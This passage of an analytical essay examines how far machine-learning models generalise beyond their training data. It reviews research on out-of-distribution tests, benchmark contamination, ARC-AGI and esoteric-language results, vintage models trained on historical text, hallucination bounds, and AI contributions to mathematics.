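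The reason seems to be that predicting legal moves does not require knowing the whole board. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves, and the models tended to treat such boards alike. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to write out the board, it often got some discs wrong but produced a board with the same legal moves as the true one. Li and colleagues' probes show that a model's activations can contain the full board, but extra training on a new task evidently does not always make use of it.

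### Speeds outside the training range

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?*, trained video-generation models on simulated clips of simple shapes that moved and collided according to the laws of mechanics. They then tested the models on familiar cases, new combinations and new values in the same kind of simulation. The models' predictions were almost perfect within the range of speeds and sizes used in training.

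New combinations of objects were harder, but training on more combinations helped. When the training clips covered six combinations, about two-thirds of the videos for new combinations were physically implausible. With 60, this fell to about a tenth. Errors were far larger for speeds and sizes outside the training range, and neither more data nor larger models solved the problem.

The mistakes suggest that the models were copying the most similar training clip. One model, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned a blue ball into a square, apparently because colour counted for more than shape in deciding which clips were similar. A model that had learned that objects keep their shape would not do this.

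These models were trained only on simple two-dimensional clips, and ordinary video is much more varied. But as with the line and the sine curve, adding more clips from the same range cannot show what happens outside it.

### A gradual way out of the distribution

Unlike a range of speeds, which has a definite edge, text can become unfamiliar gradually. *At the Edge of Understanding* studies this in the small model trained on stories without typos. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The researchers gave the model stories with typos in a growing share of the words and counted how many different features became active.

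The number of active features rose almost in a straight line as typos increased, with no sudden point at which the stories stopped being familiar. With a typo in every word, the sixth of the model's eight layers activated nearly 30% more features than with clean text. The researchers describe the extra features as spurious concepts that the model infers from the typos.

Another possible explanation is that the autoencoder, which the researchers had also trained on clean stories, needed more features to describe activations it had never seen. In that case, the feature count would still measure how unusual a story was, but not how the model had interpreted it. The researchers selected the most unusual stories for further training, using a score that combined the features with the autoencoder's reconstruction error. This reduced the model's final prediction loss on text with typos by more than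 3% compared with training on the least unusual stories, so the score did at least identify useful data.

The effect of typos on large models is harder to interpret. Typos in 5% of the words lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on exam questions from 66.7% to 51.0%, but the model's web training data must have contained many typos, so they were not new to it in the same sense.

### The strongest storms

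Weather models provide a more practical test of extrapolation, because people most need a warning when a storm is stronger than any on record. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested FourCastNet, a neural network that learns to forecast from an archive of past weather. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the archive may not contain one.

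Researchers removed all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 from a weather model's training data, then tested the model on Category 5 cyclones, the strongest kind. It predicted storms that were much too weak. The model had fresh measurements from the days before each cyclone, but its training data contained no examples of similar weather developing into such a strong storm.

In another version, the training data lacked strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, such as the North Atlantic. The model then had some skill at forecasting Category 5 cyclones there. Unlike the model in the other version, it had learned about strong storms from other oceans, so only the combination of strength and place was new to it.

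This result comes from one weather model, and its archive is too coarse to show the full strength of the winds near a cyclone's centre. Other models may extrapolate better. But *Numerical Models Outperform AI Weather Forecasts of Record-Breaking Extremes* (Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer and colleagues, 2025) later compared several leading AI models with the European weather centre's main physical model. It found a similar weakness on real records, without artificially removing any training examples.

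The AI models are often better in ordinary weather, but the physical model did better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The AI models tended to predict values closer to those in their training data, and their errors grew as records were broken by larger margins. Testing only on record-breaking days can make a model that predicts too many extremes look better than it is, so a full comparison also has to count false alarms. Still, the physical model's advantage is unsurprising, because the equations for heat and moving air also apply at temperatures higher than any in the archive.

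## How do large language models perform on tasks unlike their training text?

Developers of the largest language models do not publish their training data, so outsiders can't say exactly what is new to these models the way researchers can with small models they train themselves. Sharma and Chopra (2026) acknowledge in *EsoLang-Bench* that any claim about what lies outside such data must rest on indirect signs, such as how rarely a kind of text appears in public.

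Even when a model's training data is public, it can be hard to tell whether the model has already seen the test questions. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, could not establish this for OLMo2, a family of models with open training data. Searching a corpus of that size requires enormous indexes, and the two statistical checks they tried were mostly inconclusive.

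### Contamination

If a test question, or a close variant of it, was in a model's training data, the model may recall the answer instead of working it out. This problem is called contamination. Sharma and Chopra cite a comparison in which some models scored up to 8% lower on newly written school maths problems than on similar problems from GSM8k, a well-known test set. In another study they cite, changing the order of the answers in a multiple-choice exam lowered accuracy by up to 13%. The order does not affect which answer is right, so the models must have relied partly on surface patterns.

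Testers have four main ways to reduce the problem:

- changing a rule of a familiar task, so that the remembered answer is wrong;
- setting a familiar problem in a rare format;
- keeping the test questions private;
- using problems written after the model's training data ends, as the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench does by regularly adding new ones.

A private or recent problem can still be of a familiar type, as this year's exam resembles last year's. Changing the rules or using a rare format makes the task less familiar, but it can also make the task harder for reasons unrelated to the training data.

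### What a good score says about untested questions

Even an uncontaminated test covers only a sample of the questions people might ask. *No free delivery service* (Nickel, 2024) examines when a good score on such a sample shows that a model does well across a whole domain. One of its examples is a table of film ratings, with a row for each viewer and a column for each film. Most of the table is empty because people rate only films they have watched. Popular films also have far more ratings than obscure ones.

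Suppose each rating depends on how much the viewer likes action and romance, and on how much of each the film contains. Anna has rated only one film, which has one unit of action and one of romance, and she gave it 5. That rating alone doesn't determine how much she likes each genre. Her liking for action could be 5 and for romance 0, or the other way round, so she might give a pure action film either 5 or 0.

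In general, if a table depends on k such factors, every viewer and every film needs at least k ratings. Otherwise, infinitely many tables fit the known ratings but differ in the missing ones. Nickel proves that if all these tables are equally likely, no error estimate based on the known ratings can be trusted for the table as a whole. This includes estimates designed to correct for which films people chose to watch.

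The problem grows quickly with k because most people rate very few items. With figures that match a dataset of book ratings, a test could be valid for 58.8% of users if k = 10, but only 11.3% if k = 20 and 0.2% if k = 100. Nickel also fitted 100 different tables with k = 50 to a standard set of film ratings. All of them matched the known ratings almost perfectly, but the median difference between two tables on the missing ratings was 23% to 49% of the full range, depending on the pair.

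Nickel extends the argument to language models by replacing ratings with facts. The web covers a few famous subjects in detail and most others hardly at all, so good answers about Einstein do not show that a model can answer well about a small village in Peru.

The proof needs strong assumptions. It gives every possible question equal weight, although people ask some questions far more often than others. It also treats all tables with k factors as equally likely, which is a milder version of the assumption behind the no-free-lunch theorem, and the real world may have much more structure. Even if the assumptions hold, the model may do well on the untested questions, but the test can't show that it does. The same difficulty applies to systems that learn by acting if people test them on passively collected questions. Nickel proposes collecting more data where coverage is thin.

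Boglioni and colleagues found that which of two models appears to generalise better can depend on the test. They trained models on up to 128 examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets for the same task. After training on one dataset, the largest OPT model (an older family from Meta) scored 76.8% on a test built from science questions, while the largest OLMo2 model scored 60.7%. On a test built from sentence pairs with very similar wording, where guessing gives 50%, OPT scored 49.7% and OLMo2 scored 69.6%.

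Boglioni and colleagues compared snapshots of models taken during training to see whether those that did well on one out-of-distribution test, meaning a test unlike the training data, also did well on another. Models that do well on familiar data also tend to do better elsewhere, so the researchers first removed this effect statistically. The remaining correlation was positive for some pairs of tests and negative for others, and the pattern changed from model to model. The study covers only one task and fairly old models, but it is a good reason not to rely on a single out-of-distribution test.

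### Familiar problems in unfamiliar languages

In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues ran an early set of tests with changed rules, which they called counterfactual tasks. One was arithmetic in base 9, in which 5 + 6 is written 12, meaning one nine and two units. GPT-4 and other models of the time usually did better than chance, but clearly worse than under the normal rules. They seemed to have learned procedures that were partly general and partly tied to the usual conventions.

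Sharma and Chopra instead changed the programming language. They wrote 80 short problems, ranging from adding two numbers to standard textbook algorithms, and asked five leading models to solve them in five esoteric languages, which are deliberately strange and have almost no practical use. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, which mostly move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. It has no command for addition, so a program has to repeatedly lower one cell by 1 and raise another by 1 until the first reaches zero. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count as code.

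The models received documentation for each language. In some versions of the test, they also saw solved examples or had up to five rounds of feedback from running their code. A follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), tested coding agents on the same problems in four of the languages. The agents could edit files, run their programs any number of times, and submit up to three solutions per problem to hidden tests.

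| Language | Public code projects | Best score from prompting | GPT-5.4 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% | Not tested |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | Not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 had the best or joint best prompting score in all five esoteric languages, so the last two columns compare the same model in two set-ups for those languages. The prompting scores come from a revised version of the study. The original results, on the *EsoLang-Bench* website, were similar, with 3.8% across the esoteric languages for the best model and about 90% in Python.

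Sharma and Chopra attribute the low prompting scores to scarce training data, but the number of public projects in each language does not fit this explanation very well. Befunge-98 has fewer projects than Whitespace, yet the models did best on it. These languages may also be hard for anybody, and the study reports no human scores. Sharma and Chopra reply that AI systems have solved much harder problems, such as olympiad mathematics. But those problems were in familiar formats, and solving them doesn't show that Brainfuck is easy. They accept that a proper causal test would require researchers to invent a language and vary how much of it the model sees in training.

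Solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average. They seem to help more when the new language resembles a familiar one. According to Sharma and Chopra, *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) used languages closer to Python, and examples raised accuracy in one of them, Pyth, from 16.7% to 30.8%.

The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck code instead of writing it directly, although nobody had suggested this technique, known as metaprogramming. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced a 24,500-character program that passed every hidden test. The generator could name memory cells and reuse code, so the model didn't have to keep track of everything as it would when writing Brainfuck directly.

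When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 79, and Opus 4.6 solved 27, down from 64. GPT-5.4's 36% was still about six times the best prompting score, so running and revising programs seems to have helped a good deal even without generators.

Kimi K2.5 averaged only 11.3% across the four languages, even with the same kind of tool access. Telling weaker agents to write generators also made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without written advice, but 64 when the researchers gave it ready-made Python building blocks that contained no solutions. It apparently needed help writing generators more than it needed to be told to write them.

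The tests posed familiar problems in rare languages, so it was mainly the combination that was new. The best agents turned most of the work into Python programming, which they already knew well. Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the languages were absent from the training data. The experiment is good evidence that these models can program in uncommon languages, but it provides little evidence about passive learners, because the agents ran code and learned from the results.

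### Puzzles with a new rule each time

ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, is the longest-running series of tests designed around unfamiliar tasks. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In a typical puzzle, the first grid has green outlines, some with gaps, on a black background. In the second, the areas that an outline completely encloses have turned yellow. The solver then has to apply the rule to a new grid.

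The rule differs from puzzle to puzzle, but the examples in the prompt provide evidence of it, so the solver need not have seen it before. To limit contamination, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports top scores only on unpublished puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the first version's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and at least two members of the public solved each puzzle in the second version.

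Scores on the first version of ARC-AGI rose slowly at first, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduces. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet said o3 adapted to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had. However, OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles.

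ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, was meant to be harder for machines than the first version. Leading language models scored about 3% on it in early May 2025, but over 90% by July 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, and 97.5% on the first version.

ARC Prize reports that the winning entries in its 2024 and 2025 competitions relied partly on test-time adaptation, in which the model continues training on each new puzzle's examples before answering. The model receives new data about the rule, and its weights change, but it doesn't act on anything. A model with fixed weights would have to work out the rule from the examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning.

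### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. The player isn't given instructions or told the goal, so it has to work out how to win by trying actions and seeing what they do. A model that had seen a game's rules in training would have a large advantage, and ARC Prize again keeps the games used for official scores private.

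The score depends on how efficiently a model plays. For each level it is

(human actions / model actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1, where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If the human needed 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model gets 1%. A very low score can therefore mean either that a model failed or that it won after a lot of aimless moves. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37% at launch, and ARC Prize later revised the best launch score to 0.50%.

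| Model | Standard set-up | With the provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch (March 2026) | 0.50% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

In the newsletter *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto gives the scores for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the standard set-up. Alberto also gives a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, which came out only three months before GPT-5.6 Sol.

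The two columns differ in how much the model can remember between moves. A program called a harness shows the model the game and passes the model's actions back to it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets the model keep notes that it chooses to carry forward. The provider's version also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. A player who can't remember why it made a move is likely to repeat experiments, which is a disadvantage when every action counts.

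OpenAI described the effect of these settings on GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In the official test, the model lost its reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 7.8% without the settings and 38.3% with them. The weights were the same, so the original score partly measured the harness. For the same reason, Astra's 99.9% is not comparable with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though many headlines compare them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the provider's harness even with its reasoning effort set to none.

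Chollet considers such settings fair if they are available to every customer and the provider didn't develop them for the test. He objects to harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark. With such a harness, written by hand for one game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one, The Decoder reports. The people who wrote the harness had supplied the strategy, which didn't transfer to the unfamiliar game.

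Astra's result is more impressive because its harness was not specific to the games. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also found that it wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the game and plan its actions. EconoTimes still reported the same two scores at the end of October 2026.

### Better reasoning or more practice?

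ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's jump to stronger logical reasoning, which lets it explore and plan better in unfamiliar games. The Decoder raises the possibility that Anthropic, which developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, trained it on many similar games without seeing the private test games. If so, its training data would include games of this kind, and a higher score would not mean that the model generalises further beyond that data.

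Anthropic has not explained the gain. Developers have an incentive to train for a famous benchmark but little commercial reason to train on esoteric languages, which is partly why Sharma and Chopra chose them.

Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games. That was statistically level with two other leading models, and the improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built around common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it can't have inferred them from playing. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on games of the same genre, but the test can't show what data Anthropic used.

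Practice may itself improve generalisation. Li and Webb's small models learned an abstract rule only when their training data were varied enough. Practice on many different games could likewise teach a model how to explore an unfamiliar one. If so, the skill should carry over to games with new mechanics. The Witness results suggest that Opus 5's skill carried over only in part, though they come from one small benchmark. Boglioni and colleagues' results also suggest that a large gain on one unfamiliar test may not appear on another.

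Under either explanation, the top ARC-AGI-3 scores are not evidence about passive learners, because the leading models had reinforcement learning after their training on text and they interact with every game they play. In the earlier versions of ARC-AGI, the solver only looks at examples and then answers. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* says that these versions measured "passive fluid intelligence", but "passive" describes the puzzles, and the models that score over 90% on them are not passive learners either. GPT-3, which scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, is the only model mentioned here that was a base model when tested. It was much smaller and weaker than today's models, so its score is little evidence of how a current base model would do.

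## Can a model reach knowledge that its corpus did not contain?

The people who test a model on unfamiliar puzzles already know the solutions. It is harder to test whether a model can arrive at something nobody had written down when its training data ended. One way is to train a model only on old text and see whether it can anticipate what came later. Another is to give a current model an unsolved problem. So far the models trained on old text are small, and the strongest current models have had reinforcement learning, so neither method clearly shows what passive learners can do.

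### General relativity from the library of 1911

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. By 1911 the record contained much of what Einstein used. Experiments had shown very precisely that heavy and light bodies fall at the same rate, and mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds (43/3600 of a degree) per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein did not need to run his own experiments to get from there to his theory, just as Kepler worked out his laws from Brahe's tables.

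Success would count strongly against the information premise, because the corpus would have supported an answer that none of its sentences states. But the tester knows the answer and can easily help the model by accident, by asking about exactly the right puzzle or by picking the right theory out of many wrong ones, which nobody could have done in 1911. A fair test would set the questions using only what people knew at the time, and would count the wrong theories as well as the right one.

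### Talkie, a model from 1930

Nobody seems to have run this test on a strong model, but several groups have trained "vintage" language models on historical text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest one they know of. It has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The base version is a passive learner.

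Levine and colleagues first measured how surprising later history was to the model. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from a *New York Times* feature and calculated the surprise in bits per byte, which is the total prediction penalty (using base-2 logarithms) divided by the length of the text in bytes. One bit per byte is about the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely options for every character.

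The model's surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Surprise does not measure forecasting very well. A sentence about a moon landing could be surprising because the model gave a landing a low probability, or just because the name Apollo 11 was not in its training data. A better test would compare the model's surprise at each true description with its surprise at a false one in similar words.

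Direct questions about the future gave mixed results. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie predicted steamships would link London and New York in ten days in 2026. Ocean liners were already much faster in 1930, so the answer seems to come from older books in the corpus. The model also rated a second world war unlikely. It predicted possible conflicts between China and Japan and between Italy and Yugoslavia, but a careful newspaper reader in 1930 could have done the same.

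The programming test is more interesting, because no text from before 1931 describes Python. Levine and colleagues put a few Python functions in the prompt as examples, then gave each model 100 attempts at each problem in HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises. Vintage models solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, although larger vintage models did slightly better than smaller ones. All the vintage models' correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples.

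In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie had to write the decoding function, and did so by copying the code and changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. They may be right, but a model could also find a one-character change by luck in 100 attempts. Ciphers of this kind are ancient, so only the notation was new, and the prompt supplied examples of it.

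To find out how much the old corpus limits the model, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation. Talkie did worse than the twin on average. Removing the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

Poor scans may explain part of the remaining gap. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on text from conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. A simple automatic clean-up raised this to about 70%. A vintage model can therefore fail at something even when the original pages contained the knowledge it needed.

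### Later facts in old books

Levine and colleagues call vintage models free of contamination by construction, which is true only if no later text gets into the corpus. A library may list the wrong date for a book, or a 1960 edition of an old book may have a new introduction. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. When a user asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several of his laws, with some of the dates wrong. Levine and colleagues report that the model can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

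A few leaked facts about Roosevelt hardly affect a programming test, but a single modern footnote could reveal the central idea in a test of general relativity. A single answer also proves little about what the training data contained. The model whose answer to The Decoder called a second world war unlikely had apparently been trained on some text about that war.

The chat version has another source of modern knowledge. After training it on etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar reference works, Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers, then trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. They admit that this inevitably makes the model's behaviour less true to its period, and an earlier version answered in bullet-point lists afterwards. Only the base model is therefore suitable for a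 strict test of what a model can learn from old text.

### Models with earlier cutoffs

Other vintage models have training data that ends closer to the discoveries people want to test them on. *GPT-1905*, by the developer mhla, describes a model with 3.29 billion weights, trained on about 40 billion tokens of English books and newspapers from before 1905. Its corpus covers Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of electrons, but stops just before Einstein published special relativity. An earlier model, GPT-1900, has a slightly earlier cutoff.

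The model card for GPT-1905 reports its prediction loss but no attempt to derive relativity. A failure would be weak evidence that models cannot go beyond their corpus, because GPT-1905 has about a quarter of talkie's weights, was trained on less than a sixth as much text, and can process only 2,048 tokens at a time, too few for a long physics paper. Its corpus is also in English, while much of the relevant physics was published in German.

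Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TimeCapsule*, went back further, with a model of 1.2 billion weights trained only on texts from 1800 to 1875. When they asked about a computer, the model described a "hypertrophied lung". One would expect this from a closed picture of the world, since the model explained an unfamiliar thing using the Victorian ideas it had. Grigorian and Yaghoobian value such answers as evidence of how Victorians thought, and do not offer them as predictions.

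They also found that larger modern models predict unseen Victorian prose better than their specialist model does, so the size of a model and the breadth of its training data can outweigh a close match between that data and the test. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) adds a model with another cutoff date. Levine and colleagues hoped to release a GPT-3-level model in summer 2026. They estimate that over a trillion tokens of historical text exist, enough to train a GPT-3.5-level model. Such a model would be a fairer test, though even GPT-3.5, which was trained on text from across the web, was far from producing new physics.

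### Why a well-calibrated model makes things up

A new statement from a model may be false. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala prove a lower limit on how often calibrated models produce hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. The limit depends on monofacts, the facts that appear exactly once in the training data.

Suppose a corpus consists of a million documents, each stating what one person had for lunch on one day, and 300,000 of these facts appear only once. If we remove a document at random, there is a 30% chance that its fact appears in none of the others, because 30% of the documents contain a fact that appears only once. So about 30% of future documents from the same source should also contain a fact that is not in the corpus. This is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

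Now suppose that the model is calibrated, meaning that the statements to which it gives a certain probability really do turn up about that often in text from the same source. It must then devote about 30% of its output to lunches that are not in the corpus. It has no way to tell which of them took place, and almost none of the possible ones did, so nearly all of that 30% will be false. With a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training data, the simplest version of the limit is

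hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of documents. For a million documents the last term is 0.007. If the possible falsehoods outnumber the facts by a million to one, the term before it is 0.0003, so a perfectly calibrated model would make up at least 29% of what it says about lunches.

The proof assumes a corpus without errors, at most one fact per document and a model that writes without a prompt. A model can also avoid the limit by giving up calibration. For example, it would never be wrong if it only repeated lunches described in the corpus. Kalai and Vempala expect that training after next-word prediction can reduce hallucinations in this way.

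They also exclude "systematic" facts, which follow from rules. For example, a model can learn from other comparisons that 572 is less than 120,523, even if it has never seen these numbers together. Their theory gives no statistical reason for a model to get such facts wrong.

### Between the obvious and the arbitrary

In science, a corpus usually gives a model some basis for choosing among statements it has not seen. For example, a corpus that describes lithium chloride, sodium chloride and potassium chloride makes rubidium chloride a good guess, even if it never mentions that compound. Without any such basis, a model would almost never make a discovery.

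Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, add this kind of structure to the theory. They divide unseen statements into a "frontier" of reasonable candidates and a much larger set of arbitrary ones. Given the training data, each statement on the frontier has a probability between α and β of being true. Let γ be the average of these probabilities, weighted by how often the model produces each statement. Within the frontier, the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations is then

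γ / (1 − γ).

If γ = 0.1, a model produces one discovery for every nine errors. At γ = 0.5 it produces one for every error.

This ratio only restates that when a tenth of the candidates are true, nine tenths are false. It also leaves out the arbitrary statements, nearly all of which are false. Suppose 30% of the model's output is unseen and half of that falls outside the frontier. With γ = 0.1, discoveries make up 1.5% of the output and errors 28.5%, or 19 errors for every discovery.

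The more substantial claim is that discoveries increase with the monofact rate. Write μ for that rate and ρ for the share of unseen output that falls outside the frontier. Ignoring miscalibration and terms that shrink in large samples, Uzunoglu and colleagues show that

α(1 − ρ)μ ≤ expected share of discoveries ≤ βμ.

On this account, facts that appear only once are troublesome but also useful, because they show that the corpus has not exhausted its source. There may therefore be true statements that the corpus does not contain.

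The theory does not explain where the frontier comes from, and Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate. It also fits mathematics badly, because its probabilities reflect what the data support but not how much work it takes to find that out. In the theory, a statement is obvious if the training data already determine that it is true, so any theorem that follows from known axioms is obvious, even if mathematicians have spent a century looking for the proof.

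### New materials and DNA edits

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the theory by training models on datasets with different shares of rare examples. In the materials task, a model receives a list of chemical elements, some required properties and the positions of the atoms in a crystal, but not which element occupies each position. It must name the exact formula. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database, and the test formulas first appeared in a copy from September 2025. The two models, gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI and gemma-3-12b-it from Google, had finished their original training on text before either date.

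For each dataset, the researchers chose 10,000 examples, with a fixed share from chemical systems (sets of elements) that appeared only once. After training on these, the models trained on another 4,000 examples with written reasoning. The table shows how often gpt-oss-20b found the right formula in at least one of 16 attempts.

| Input | No system appears once | Half of examples | Every system appears once |
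|---|---|---|---|
| With atom positions | 21.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Without atom positions | 13.9% | 15.3% | 20.6% |

The atom positions came from the material the model was supposed to discover, so they revealed part of the answer. Scores fell without them, but the benefit of rare examples was about the same. Given only the list of elements, the best model still found 13.9% of the formulas, none of which were in the training examples. About 72% of the test materials belonged to chemical systems absent from those examples.

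The genomics task used stretches of DNA 200 bases long. Given the original sequence and the measured change in activity in each of three human cell types, the model had to name the single edit that caused the change. An example counted as rare if no other training sequence shared more than 150 bases with it. The datasets had 20,000 examples, followed by 4,000 with written reasoning. Both models again found more of the right edits as the share of rare examples grew. But models trained only on DNA did poorly on materials, and rare DNA examples did not help them there.

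These experiments show that rare examples can help, but they support the theory less well than Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest. According to the theory, a well-calibrated model can make almost no discoveries when the monofact rate is zero. Yet gpt-oss-20b found over a fifth of the new formulas at that rate. One reason may be that the researchers counted chemical systems that appear once, while the theorems are about individual facts that appear once. Even if every system in a dataset appears twice, every formula may appear only once.

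The theorems also concern new cases from the same source as the training data. The later materials had a noticeably different mix of elements, and Uzunoglu and colleagues accept that their prediction may not hold for these materials. On held-out materials from the 2024 copy, rare examples increased both discoveries and errors, as the theory predicts. On the later materials, 98% to 99% of the output was new whatever the dataset, and rare examples turned some of the errors into discoveries. This result is better for discovery, but it is not the effect the theorems describe.

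Another explanation is that datasets with more rare systems are more varied. To rule this out, the researchers drew 10,000 examples from exactly 5,000 systems each time, and rare examples still helped. But with both totals fixed, making some systems rarer gives the others more examples. With no rare systems, every system has two examples. When 4,000 systems appear once, the other 1,000 have six each. A model might learn more chemistry from six compounds of the same elements than from two, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of rarity.

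The written reasoning may have caused leakage, as with talkie's chat version. Claude Opus 5 wrote it in 2026, after the test materials had appeared, and could see the right answer for each training example. The same trend appeared before this stage, so leakage probably does not explain it. The models had no contact with a laboratory during these experiments, so everything they added had to come from fixed data. But chemists and biologists had already found all the right answers, and without them nobody could have identified the correct 27.8%.

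### Proofs that nobody had written down

Mathematics is different because a proof can show that an answer is right without any new observation. A model that found a proof nobody had written down would not violate the data-processing inequality, since the axioms in its corpus already imply the theorem.

One of the clearest examples is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Uzunoglu and colleagues list this counterexample among the recent results to which AI models contributed. The conjecture is about rules that use polynomials to turn one point into another. It says that if a rule's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the rule stretches or shrinks small areas, is a constant other than zero, then polynomials can also undo the rule. For example, the rule that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and sending (u, v) to (u − v², v) undoes it.

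In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on X a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with Claude Fable 5. Akhil Mathew had suggested the problem. People therefore chose the question and presented the result. The model is also not a passive learner, because Anthropic trains its Claude models with reinforcement learning.

A result like this is unusually easy to check. A known theorem implies that any counterexample over the complex numbers must send two different points to the same place. Anyone with algebra software can calculate the determinant, confirm that it is constant, and then check that the two points give the same output. The check is valid whether or not the model had good reasons for proposing these polynomials, and however many wrong ones came first. Even with nine errors for every discovery, a search with a quick and reliable check would be very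 productive.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also mention contributions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and an OpenAI model's disproof in May 2026 of a central conjecture in discrete geometry, which they describe as externally verified. A problem on a list of open questions may already have a published solution that the list's editors missed, so a correct answer does not always show that a model went beyond its corpus. Editors are less likely to have missed a solution to a famous conjecture, because it would have attracted attention.

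In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a much bigger result, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that obeys these equations always stays smooth. OpenAI presented a construction in which the flow "blows up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Specialists have to follow every step of an argument like this to confirm it, and can't just put in two points. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, waits at least two years after publication before considering a prize.

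A proof checker can verify some of a model's results. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many of them come with proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, so not all 722 manuscripts can be counted as established theorems.

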